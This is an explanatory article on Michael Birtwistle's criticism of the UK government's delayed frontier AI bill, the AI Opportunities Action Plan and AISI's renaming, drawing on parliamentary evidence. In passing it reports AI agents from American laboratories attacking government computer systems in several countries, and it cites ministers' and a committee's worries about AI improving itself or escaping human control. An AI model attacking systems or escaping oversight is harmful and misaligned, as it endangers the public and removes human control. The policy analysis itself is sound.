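# Michael Birtwistle on Labour's AI bill and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

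## Who Birtwistle is and what happened to the promised AI bill

Michael Birtwistle is Associate Director for law and policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and artificial intelligence (AI). According to his institute profile, he works on the legal and regulatory tools for governing AI, mostly in the UK and the European Union. He came to the institute from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body to the UK government, where he led the work on regulation and advised on government publications about AI governance. He was a lead author of the CDEI's first AI Barometer, which his speaker's page for AI Summit London describes as an analysis of AI's opportunities, risks and governance problems across several sectors. Before joining the CDEI, he worked on civil justice at the Law Society and on charities in public services at NCVO, the umbrella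 body for English charities. He still held the Ada Lovelace Institute post in October 2026, when *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quoted him under that title.

Since Labour came to power in July 2024, Birtwistle has particularly criticised its promised law on the most powerful AI models, which ministers have not introduced, and its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The January 2025 plan is a programme for spreading AI through the economy and the public sector.

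The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. The foundation's partners, according to an institute recruitment pack, included the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and the British Academy, but also techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The institute's mission, according to its *Strategy 2025-28* (2025), is to make "data and AI work for people and society".

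### Governing AI without an AI law

The UK has no general statute on AI. The last Conservative government decided against one in a March 2023 white paper (a formal policy statement). The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* explains that ministers feared a cross-sector law with a single AI regulator would hold back innovation and respond too slowly to new technology. They instead gave existing regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision). The principles have no legal force of their own. Companies are bound by the laws each regulator already enforces, such as data protection, equality, competition or consumer law.

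If an employer uses AI to sift job applications and the tool discriminates against women, the employer may be breaking equality law. Data protection law also governs what happens to applicants' details. But no regulator specialises in recruitment, and hardly any rules apply to the firm that built the underlying model.

Labour kept this arrangement. In a June 2025 parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the science minister, Lord Vallance, wrote that "AI is not unregulated in the UK" and that existing regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Four months later, Birtwistle told a parliamentary committee that the UK does regulate AI, "but only incidentally and not well". The two disagree less about the facts than these quotes suggest. Vallance was talking about the use of AI, while Birtwistle complained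 that very few rules cover its development, fine-tuning, hosting or sale, except in safety fields such as medicine. He also complained that whole areas of use, including recruitment, benefits and tax administration, have no regulator of their own.

For the most capable models, the government relies on the AI Safety Institute (AISI), called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The UK founded it after hosting the 2023 AI safety summit, and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls it the world's first state-backed body for evaluating the safety of advanced AI models. AISI, a research organisation inside government, has depended on companies agreeing to let it test their models, and the promised bill was supposed to change that.

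### The pledge and the first delay

In the 2024 general election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, quotes the pledge and contrasts it with the far broader scope of the EU's AI Act. So from the start, Labour was proposing an exception to the regulator-led system rather than a replacement for it.

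The pledge had already softened by the new government's first King's Speech on 17 July 2024, in which the monarch read out ministers' legislative plans for the session of Parliament. The speech had one line on AI, in which ministers undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for companies building the most powerful models. This was a weaker commitment than introducing legislation. Bird & Bird found nothing about the law's likely content in either the speech or the briefing notes.

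Gaia Marcus, the institute's director, welcomed the confirmation of the manifesto commitment the same day, but told ministers they would need to "maintain momentum" (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). She hoped for a bill early in the Parliament and called rules for the most advanced models only a first step towards a comprehensive framework. Birtwistle later argued along similar lines.

For some months ministers sounded as if a bill was close. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* quotes Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, as saying on 26 July 2024 that the government remained committed to AI legislation. In November he said he would introduce the law within the next year, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

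The government never published a draft of that first bill, but according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, it would have required companies to hand over their models to AISI for testing. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* describes the same duty, applied to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. This narrow design would have written into law something the leading companies were already doing voluntarily.

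City AM reported that the bill was expected before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 both outlets reported that it had slipped to the summer at the earliest. They attributed the delay to British ministers' fear of a backlash from Donald Trump's new administration and their reluctance to discourage investment by American technology firms. Trump had returned to office in January and repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI.

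That explanation is plausible, but for early 2025 it rests on anonymous briefing. City AM attributed the new timing to three unnamed Labour sources, and ministers gave no such reason on the record at the time. According to the UK Parliament transcript, when Vallance was asked by MPs on 11 February 2025 whether Trump's repeal of the order had affected the drafting, he replied that "there is no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like, and that AISI was carrying on as before. TechRepublic quotes Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, as saying that her committee had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to criticism of Europe's approach by JD Vance, the US vice-president, and Elon Musk. A cabinet minister publicly said something close to this explanation in December 2026.

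Vallance told the MPs that the bill would cover only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It would also put AISI on a statutory footing, which means an Act of Parliament would establish the institute and define its role. A public consultation would come before the bill, though he could give no dates.

### A bill that grew and shrank

During 2025, ministers described the bill in ways that are hard to reconcile. In April, Hersey (2025) reported in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist* that Vallance had told lawmakers the bill would deal with artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities across the board, and would leave out anything an existing regulator already covered. Hersey took this as a sign that the bill was now reserved for more advanced AI than people had expected.

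By June Kyle wanted to expand the bill into a comprehensive one covering copyright as well as safety, Tech Monitor wrote, citing a report in *The Guardian* that quoted him. Copyright had become a bitter quarrel between the government and the creative industries, who objected to AI companies training models on their work. Because of its wider scope, the bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, which sources expected to open with a King's Speech in about May 2026. In July 2025 the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) told its clients not to expect UK AI legislation "any time soon".

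The government did not publish a consultation, which could have settled which version of the bill ministers meant. On 21 July 2025 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for AI legislation, asked in the House of Lords when the consultation would be published (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In September Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary, and supporters of the bill urged her to take it up.

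This was the position when Birtwistle gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) on 29 October 2025. The JCHR has six members from the Commons and six from the Lords, and examines how well government policy and legislation respect human rights. It had launched an inquiry into AI in July, and this was the first public hearing. Birtwistle sat on the opening panel with Sarah Kiden, who researches how non-experts understand and use AI at the University of Southampton, and Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster. The transcript, published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), is the fullest statement of his views on the record, though it is uncorrected, meaning the witnesses had not had the chance to amend their words.

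The chair, Lord Alton of Liverpool, asked how worried the committee should be about the state of UK regulation. Birtwistle said that the consultation on the promised bill had been "delayed into the new year, if rumours are to be believed". He expected a very narrow bill, aimed, in the government's phrase, at "tomorrow's models, not today's".

That second remark seems inconsistent with Kyle's comprehensive bill of four months earlier, but it matches what Vallance had told lawmakers in April. The government may have dropped the broader version when Kyle left, or the two versions may never have been reconciled. There is no way to tell without a published text. Despite his contacts, Birtwistle was also relying on ministers' remarks.

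The rumoured timing proved too optimistic. On 17 November 2025, a government spokesperson told the Lords that ministers "do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" and could not confirm when any bill would come (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). The consultation had still not appeared when the new year began. In March, Lewis Silkin (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that a bill was unlikely to feature in the coming King's Speech. Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King's Speech* described the twenty months since Labour's first King's Speech as "no bill, no consultation and very little comment".

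The King opened the new session on 13 May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the number of bills in the programme at 37. None was an AI bill, although Kyle had postponed his comprehensive bill to this session. The privacy professionals' association IAPP called the omission conspicuous, given how often Labour had repeated its commitment, and noted that the government had scattered digital policy across many other pieces of legislation.

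### Under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and gave AI a higher rank in government. On 20 July Kanishka Narayan, until then a junior minister, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence with the right to attend Cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights welcomed this in its final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after ten evidence sessions. The committee wanted a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, much more than Labour had ever promised.

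At Labour's conference that month, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reported. Accounts of the government's formal reply to the JCHR conflict. A group of organisations and experts complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, that the reply had been due on 14 November and had still not come. A day later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) dated the reply to 20 November and said it stressed the role of existing regulators. If Business Quarter is right, the government had replied but had not agreed to the bill the committee wanted.

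The government may gain some powers over AI companies through a different bill. In October it tabled a new clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services from attack. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), however, describes the bill purely as a cyber security measure in its 30 November news release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, with tougher rules for health, energy and water services and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

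That release accompanied Burnham's appearance before the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned that AI was nearing the point where it could improve itself without human direction. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Its four parts are human control of AI systems, openness by developers about risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for public benefit. He did not announce an AI bill. When asked about one, he indicated that common international principles should come first, and Business Quarter found no timetable for domestic legislation. If that order were followed literally, a bill would come after the G20 summit in November 2027, more than three years after the manifesto, though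 Burnham accepted that governments might have to begin on safeguards before the summit.

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, saying that the UK could not simply "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his main worry was that the country might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed its own law. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. That objection could be compatible with a discretionary power to inspect, of the kind Smith describes, but not with the bill that the press described in Labour's first months, since compulsory testing was the core of it.

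## Birtwistle's case for binding rules and a wider bill

Birtwistle was calling for compulsory rules before Labour took office. On 7 February 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) published his comments on the Conservative government's response to the consultation on its AI white paper. He called the creation of AISI and a central team to track AI risks "promising first steps", but described the policy as "all eyes, no hands". The government could now watch for risks, but it had not given itself the powers or the money to prevent them, or to react well when something went wrong.

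Birtwistle compared the extra £10 million that ministers had offered regulators with the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that Britain spends on safety in other critical industries. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because the £10 million came on top of the regulators' existing budgets. He did not say which industries he meant.

Birtwistle argued that without legislation, the policy would depend on the goodwill of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta. He said the evidence showed that only "hard rules enshrined in law" would make those who build AI and those who put it to use comply, but he cited none of it in the statement. His argument about timing is stronger. A law takes a year or more to pass, and in about that time ChatGPT had gone from a niche research area to the fastest-adopted digital product in history. He did not want ministers to wait for companies to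 stop cooperating, or for another scandal like the one at the Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software.

Most of this applied equally to Labour. The gaps in coverage that he described to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 were largely those he had pointed out under the Conservatives. In 2024 he had attacked a Conservative data bill for loosening the rules on automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes decisions about people with little or no human involvement. He said Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act had now made such decisions easier. AISI still relied on companies' cooperation. But he no longer offered praise, and called the government's public position on AI "uncritical and deregulatory".

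### Why he wants duties on developers

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP on the committee, asked Birtwistle whether it was better to regulate despite uncertainty or to wait and risk acting too late. Birtwistle rejected the premise, saying that understanding of current AI risks was "mature" after seven years of government work and two international AI safety reports. He saw little reasonable doubt about the existence or causes of the risks he had described, such as discrimination by automated systems. He was less sure about extreme risks, such as those to critical infrastructure, but thought it sensible to prepare for some of them.

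Sarah Kiden, sitting beside him, was more cautious. She quoted the American engineer Missy Cummings as saying that it is sometimes good to be second. That is a fair argument for learning from other countries' mistakes, but Britain could no longer have been first, because the EU had already passed its AI Act in 2024. It is harder for Birtwistle to answer Kiden's remark that even specialists do not know what a good metric for safety would be. Legislators may be certain that hiring software can discriminate but still not know which test and score should keep it off the market.

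A few companies train large models, other firms build products on them, and employers, councils and hospitals buy the products. Birtwistle told the committee that if the original model tends to discriminate, that tendency will spread to everything built on it. The organisations that buy the products cannot audit the model for this fault and may lack the technical understanding to try. Kevin Fong said that doctors learn the limits of the machine that traces a patient's heartbeat, so they can take responsibility for interpreting its readings, but they cannot find out in the same way how an AI system arrived at its answer.

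Birtwistle concluded that the law should impose duties at the stage where companies build models, because those companies are best able to manage the risk. He returned to this argument in October 2026, after reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government computer systems in several countries. He told Breese that the agents' developers and deployers, in this case OpenAI, were "the only actors that could have changed the outcome".

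The government once came close to the same view. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*, early findings from a government review suggested that gaps in the law made it hard to hold AI developers to account. Business users might be taking on risks they did not fully understand, which could put others off adopting AI.

The argument works best for faults already in the model. A deployer can also introduce faults, for example by instructing a sound model to look for people who resemble the deployer's past recruits. Upstream duties would not address these faults, so Birtwistle's case for them does not remove the need for rules on use.

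### The dispute over a narrow bill

Birtwistle objected to a bill about "tomorrow's models, not today's" because he expected it to offer no meaningful way to manage the effects of recent systems such as ChatGPT. Millions of people already used ChatGPT, and employers could buy CV-scanning tools that ran on similar models. If ministers kept setting the threshold above current models, the law would not cover any model while businesses were building it into their products.

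The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, has defended a narrower first bill. Its paper *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain needs a comprehensive strategy, with adequate resources and powers for sector regulators and a roadmap for filling the gaps, but argues that "not everything has to go into this first bill". The two institutes therefore disagree more about the order of work than about the eventual goal.

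Peter Kyle's plan to add copyright helped push the bill into another parliamentary session, a delay that supporters of the narrow version would have feared. But ministers had not introduced the narrow version in their first year either, and legislating in stages only helps if the first stage becomes law.

### How his legal tools would work

Birtwistle told the committee that people often present a false choice between leaving AI unregulated and imposing a heavy rulebook that stifles innovation. He proposed several kinds of rule between these extremes, and hiring software is a good example of how they would fit together.

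Suppose a developer trains a language model that tends to mark down CVs with gaps for maternity leave. A software firm builds a screening product on the model, and a retailer with 200 staff buys it. A rejected applicant would have to find out that software had screened her CV before she could bring a discrimination claim, and the claim would be against a retailer that knew nothing about the fault. Birtwistle mentioned that Amazon had withdrawn its own recruitment tool years earlier. Unlike the retailer, Amazon could examine its tool because it had built it.

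He would begin with transparency duties, particularly for the largest companies. He called these "no regrets" requirements because any later system of regulation would need them. In this case, the developer might have to disclose how it had tested the model for bias and what it found. Disclosure would not itself remove the bias, but the software firm could then correct for it or choose another model.

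Birtwistle then turned to framework laws, taking the Automated Vehicles Act as his model. Such a law sets up institutions, gives them powers and lets them write the detailed standards later. An AI regulator could develop a bias test for hiring software and revise it as the technology changed, without a new Act each time. This partly answers Kiden's concern about measurement. The drawback is that neither Parliament nor businesses would know at the outset how strict the standards would be.

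Pre-market requirements are conditions that a product must meet before anyone may sell or deploy it. The maker of a medicine, for example, must first show that it is safe. The software firm might have to show that its tool gave equivalent candidates equivalent scores whether or not they had taken maternity leave. This would protect the applicant best, since a tool that failed would never reach her, but it would delay launches the most.

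Birtwistle first described powers to withdraw products after release as something the government could hold in reserve, without necessarily imposing requirements on companies before launch. By the end of the hearing, he was recommending both withdrawal powers and pre-launch requirements. If evidence of bias emerged, a regulator could order the screening tool, or even the model underneath it, off the UK market. But withdrawing a model would disrupt every product that depended on it, including those that worked well. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Swayne later asked Kanishka Narayan how a public service would keep running if its AI turned out to break the law. Narayan supposed that the service would have to move to another system.

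Birtwistle also wanted to change liability rules, which determine who pays for harm, so that companies had a reason to keep managing risks after release. If the applicant won compensation from the retailer, the retailer's chance of recovering the money from the software firm or the developer would depend largely on its contracts. Contracts are the main way to divide liability in an AI supply chain, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, which summarises a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on technology and private law.

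The strongest counter-argument to Birtwistle on liability is the taskforce's conclusion in July 2026 that English law can generally deal with harm caused by AI, as reported by Freshfields (2026). That conclusion does not settle whether the law gives the right company an incentive to prevent the harm, since a court may readily enforce a contract under which the developer bears none of the risk.

Under procurement rules, as Kiden explained, buyers can require certain things of a developer and refuse to buy if they do not get them. A large public body could insist on seeing bias tests, but the retailer with 200 staff probably could not. Procurement would therefore help applicants to some employers much more than others.

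All of this needs regulators who can enforce it. Birtwistle said that the medicines regulator could examine its whole supply chain but that most others could not. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the law most relevant to the rejected applicant, had said its funding limited its response to AI. Three regulators gave evidence to the same committee in February 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports their warning that statutory powers alone would not be enough. Regulators have an obvious interest in asking for money, but they also lack some legal powers. When a committee member, Baroness Chakrabarti, told Narayan that none of the three could stop a new AI product from going into use, he did not dispute it.

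Birtwistle responded to the fear of deterring investment by saying that a good regulator can give a green light as well as a red one. He cited facial recognition, where police forces had complained that unclear law kept them from making beneficial use of the technology. This is decent evidence that missing rules can slow adoption, but it has little bearing on the ministers' main worry, that American developers might invest or launch their models elsewhere. Birtwistle gave the committee no estimate of what his proposals would cost those companies.

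### Five tests and the lessons of other industries

In August 2025, while the government was preparing to consult on its bill, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for it. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) says they include who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene. The bill that newspapers had described earlier that year would have done reasonably well on the second, because companies would have had to give AISI their models for testing. It looked weak on the third, because nothing in the newspaper reports suggested that AISI could have blocked a release.

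The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AI rules to resemble those for aviation and pharmaceuticals. Its report *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) drew lessons for AI from the regulation of other high-tech sectors, among them pharmaceuticals, financial services and climate change. Birtwistle did not write the report, but his institute profile lists it as featured work. *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives the first lesson as AI's need for independent, well-resourced institutions with adequate legal powers. Birtwistle asked the committee for much the same a year later.

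Narayan rejects the comparison with medicines and told the committee that AI was much more like the internet. He has a point about general-purpose models, because a trial can test a drug for its stated use, but a language model may have thousands of uses. The comparison works better for the screening tool, which has one use. Pre-market approval may therefore be easiest to design for finished products, but Birtwistle sees the largest gap earlier in the supply chain.

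### The EU's law and Narayan's objections

When the committee's chair asked where AI was effectively regulated, Birtwistle pointed to the EU. He correctly listed the main parts of its AI Act, including requirements for high-risk systems, a specific regulator and special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. But the high-risk requirements, which cover recruitment tools, did not yet apply. Three weeks after the hearing, the European Commission proposed postponing them.

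He also said that almost all the major AI companies were "signatories". He seems to have meant signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose models, since companies do not sign laws. King & Spalding's *EU UK AI Round Up July 2025* (2025) notes the code's publication. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act, and Meta refused. Under the Act itself, the Commission has since gained the kind of powers that Birtwistle found missing in Britain. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

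Narayan answers, as Lord Vallance did before him, that Britain already has much of the law it needs. In February 2026 he told the committee that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while AISI examines leading models beforehand. He saw no reason to put AISI on a statutory footing, though he would keep the question under review.

He preferred to legislate for particular harms. Ministers had found that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, for example, and had sought powers to include them. They had also decided that developers should face specific criminal liability for models that can create child sexual abuse material. So the government accepts that the law can sometimes reach developers directly. But legislating for one harm at a time works only if someone is looking for gaps, and when Chi Onwurah asked whether anyone had reviewed the gaps in AI regulation as a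 whole, Narayan said he had not seen such a review.

By September Narayan had another reason not to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit, but the law doesn't ban developing the model.

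Even if Narayan were right, he was talking about models built in Britain, whereas Birtwistle is concerned with any model used there. That wider aim is difficult because Britain's main leverage over foreign developers is access to its market, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears that some would rather do without it.

### What the human rights committee recommended

Birtwistle ended his evidence with two recommendations. He wanted a system that made those building AI manage its risks, through pre-market requirements, standards and powers to remove products. He also wanted the government to fund and empower existing regulators.

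The Joint Committee on Human Rights' September 2026 report is close to the first. The committee found that powerful developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often in a worse position to spot risks. It wanted responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that every company in the supply chain for a high-risk system would have to carry out due diligence, according to its role and the seriousness of the risk. Systems that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. The committee suggested the EU's Act as a possible starting point, although its new chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country's current approach was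 fit for purpose.

On other points the committee went further than Birtwistle. He had asked for stronger existing regulators, while it proposed a single new oversight body. It also wanted to ban some uses of AI, including software that infers people's emotions, and to prohibit very powerful systems that might escape human control. Birtwistle had criticised emotion-reading technology at the hearing but had not asked for bans.

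The overlap does not show that he persuaded the committee. It heard many other witnesses, received more than 70 written submissions and had its own specialist adviser. Baroness Kennedy, a committee member, asked who should be responsible for faults in a long supply chain before Birtwistle had addressed the question.

A second committee, starting from concerns about frontier AI, reached some of the same conclusions. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. They include a lack of statutory powers to access models and weaknesses in pre-release safety evidence, powers to stop dangerous systems, and liability.

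It is unclear whether the government has replied to the human rights committee, because accounts conflict. Ten people signed the Open Rights Group letter complaining of the government's silence, including the heads of that group and of Big Brother Watch. They asked for duties across the whole life of an AI system, an independent regulator and a ban on technologies incompatible with human rights. They also wanted Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it has signed. Nobody from the Ada Lovelace Institute signed the letter, so its demands should not be attributed to Birtwistle.

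## His criticism of the Action Plan and the growth agenda

While the promised bill was delayed, Labour's other main AI policy moved quickly. Within days of the 2024 election, the government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a plan for making the most of AI. Peter Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. Its 50 recommendations had three goals: to lay the foundations for AI, spread its use through government and the economy, and build British companies at the frontier.

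### What Clifford proposed and what the government delivered

The foundations are mostly computers, data and people. Clifford wanted the AI Research Resource, public computing capacity for researchers and start-ups, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. Private data centres would get faster planning approval and easier access to power in designated AI Growth Zones. A National Data Library would open at least five valuable public datasets to AI researchers and companies.

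To spread adoption, public bodies would look for promising uses of AI, pilot them quickly and roll out the successful ones nationally. For the third goal, Clifford proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI. It would invest in AI companies and help them find computing power, data and staff, in return for a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed.

Clifford called this an asymmetric bet. Britain would still gain from using today's systems if AI progress slowed, but if progress continued, a country without a stake would leave the important decisions to others. The bet compares investing too much with investing too little. It leaves out the harm that badly chosen systems might do to the people they are used on, which is most of what worries Birtwistle.

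Eight of the recommendations concern regulation, safety and assurance (checking that an AI system works as its maker claims). Clifford thought Britain's "pro-innovation approach" was a strength to preserve, but wrote that the government must protect citizens, especially marginalised groups, from the most significant risks. He asked ministers to keep funding AISI, to explain soon how they would regulate frontier models, and to pay for more AI expertise at the regulators. Regulators would also have to report every year on how they had enabled growth and innovation through AI. If regulators proved too cautious, ministers might give a central body the power to license trials that override a sector's rules.

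In its response the same day, DSIT agreed to 47 of the recommendations, partly agreed to two and referred the one on copyright to a consultation already under way. On AISI, it went further than Clifford had asked, promising to consult on legislation for the next generation of the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. It gave spring 2025 as the date for this.

A year later the government counted 38 of the 50 actions as complete. DSIT's progress review, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), reports that the government had designated five AI Growth Zones, switched on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and worked with companies to deliver over a million AI courses. AI now assisted with a third of NHS chest X-rays. The review attributes £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs to the zones, but it also lists moving them "from designation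 to delivery" as remaining work, so many of those jobs presumably do not exist yet. It does not mention the promised consultation or AISI's statutory footing.

### "Uncritical and deregulatory"

ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* carried the Ada Lovelace Institute's launch-day reaction, which came from its director, Gaia Marcus. She was mainly concerned about data. She said that people had strong views about the use of their health records and that ministers should remember the past backlash against sharing them.

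Birtwistle's known assessment of the plan came nine months later and is much broader. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government's public positioning on AI was "uncritical and deregulatory at present". He said the plan had significant ambitions for adoption but "little action on mitigating AI risks and no mention of human rights".

He was right about human rights. Clifford never uses the phrase, or the words "bias" and "discrimination", although he does mention privacy, ethics and data protection when discussing which datasets to release. The omission matters because a large part of the plan urges public bodies to adopt AI quickly, and the Human Rights Act binds public bodies more directly than other organisations, even if one could argue that a growth plan needn't restate laws that apply anyway.

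His criticism that the plan takes "little action" on risk is also fair. The plan does take some, by funding AISI, training regulators and developing assurance tools, but it proposes no specific new power for a regulator to stop a harmful product. The only new regulatory power that Clifford describes in detail is the one to override existing rules.

Birtwistle went too far in telling the committee that ministers had announced no plans to address the gaps in regulators' capability and resources. In January, they had accepted Clifford's recommendation on this. The sums were small, though. The one-year review lists a £3.6 million fund for regulators' AI capability and £8.9 million for a broader innovation fund, compared with up to £500 million for UK Sovereign AI. The gap gives some idea of the government's priorities, even though investing in companies costs more than training officials.

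He then gave the committee what he called "a bit of a shopping list" of evidence for a shift towards deregulation. The items vary in quality.

The government had asked regulators to explain how they would support growth, and some had a legal duty to consider it. That duty predates the Action Plan, which refers to it as an existing obligation, but Labour now wants to strengthen it. *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the King's Speech in May 2026, would do so.

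Birtwistle also said that the government had committed to cutting the costs of regulation on business by 25%, which overstates the target. Kingman and Vadera (2026) explain in *Taming Leviathan* that it covers only administrative costs, which firms incur in showing that they comply. It leaves out policy costs, which come from doing what the rules require. If the law made a software firm test its hiring tool for bias, the testing would be a policy cost and the paperwork an administrative one. The government could therefore meet its target without weakening the testing requirement.

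Kingman and Vadera want less regulation, and their complaint is almost the reverse of Birtwistle's. They argue that ministers face constant pressure to add rules, and that even holding total costs at their July 2024 level would require savings to offset the regulations introduced since then. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found that the two departments in charge of the 25% cut lacked a "robust plan" for achieving it, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

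The weakest item concerns the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had been studying the market for large AI models. Birtwistle said that a former Amazon executive had replaced its chair, and that it had then dropped its investigation into "the Microsoft and OpenAI merger". Ministers did replace the chair in January 2025 with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. But Microsoft and OpenAI had not merged. The CMA was examining whether Microsoft's investment partnership with OpenAI legally counted as a merger, and in March 2025 it decided that it did not, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. Gurr arrived before that decision, but Birtwistle gave the committee no evidence that his appointment affected it.

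He also cited the Data (Use and Access) Act and the renaming of AISI.

### From AI safety to AI security

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

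Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. That is only partly true. According to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak said when he founded the institute in 2023 that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, noted that it had also invited grant applications on such subjects.

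Birtwistle told reporters he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut any attention to bias from the institute's scope. He said a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through AISI might now go unaddressed, and it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan for them. He also told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority.

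He also warned of a "real risk" that inaction on bias would turn public opinion against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which he raised again with the committee in October, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly based on a risk-scoring system. AISI, under either name, would probably never have examined such a system, because it tests frontier models. Its work could have mattered more for bias in the large models that other companies build products on.

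The timing of the new name encouraged suspicion because Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Meyer saw the name as part of a strategy of aligning with Donald Trump. The government said it had not signed because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

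Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller defence in a letter to Chi Onwurah. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months, and that the public expected an institute like this to deal with the most serious dangers. He said his department was handling bias through other programmes, including its work on assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for bias and discrimination. He also wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, as opposed to risks from people misusing them. That answers Meyer's impression that AISI had stopped worrying about AI escaping human control.

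The letter also partly answers Birtwistle, because it names a plan. But a scheme that helps innovators develop remedies is a poor substitute for an expert public body that can test leading models for the fault. Kyle could fairly reply that a specialist team has limited time, and that a mistake about biological weapons would be far harder to undo than one about hiring software.

AISI has grown since. It received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and by January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, according to DSIT. It also runs an international project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It has kept some interest in social effects, publishing a study in *Science* on how AI persuades people, but the review's account of its work does not include bias.

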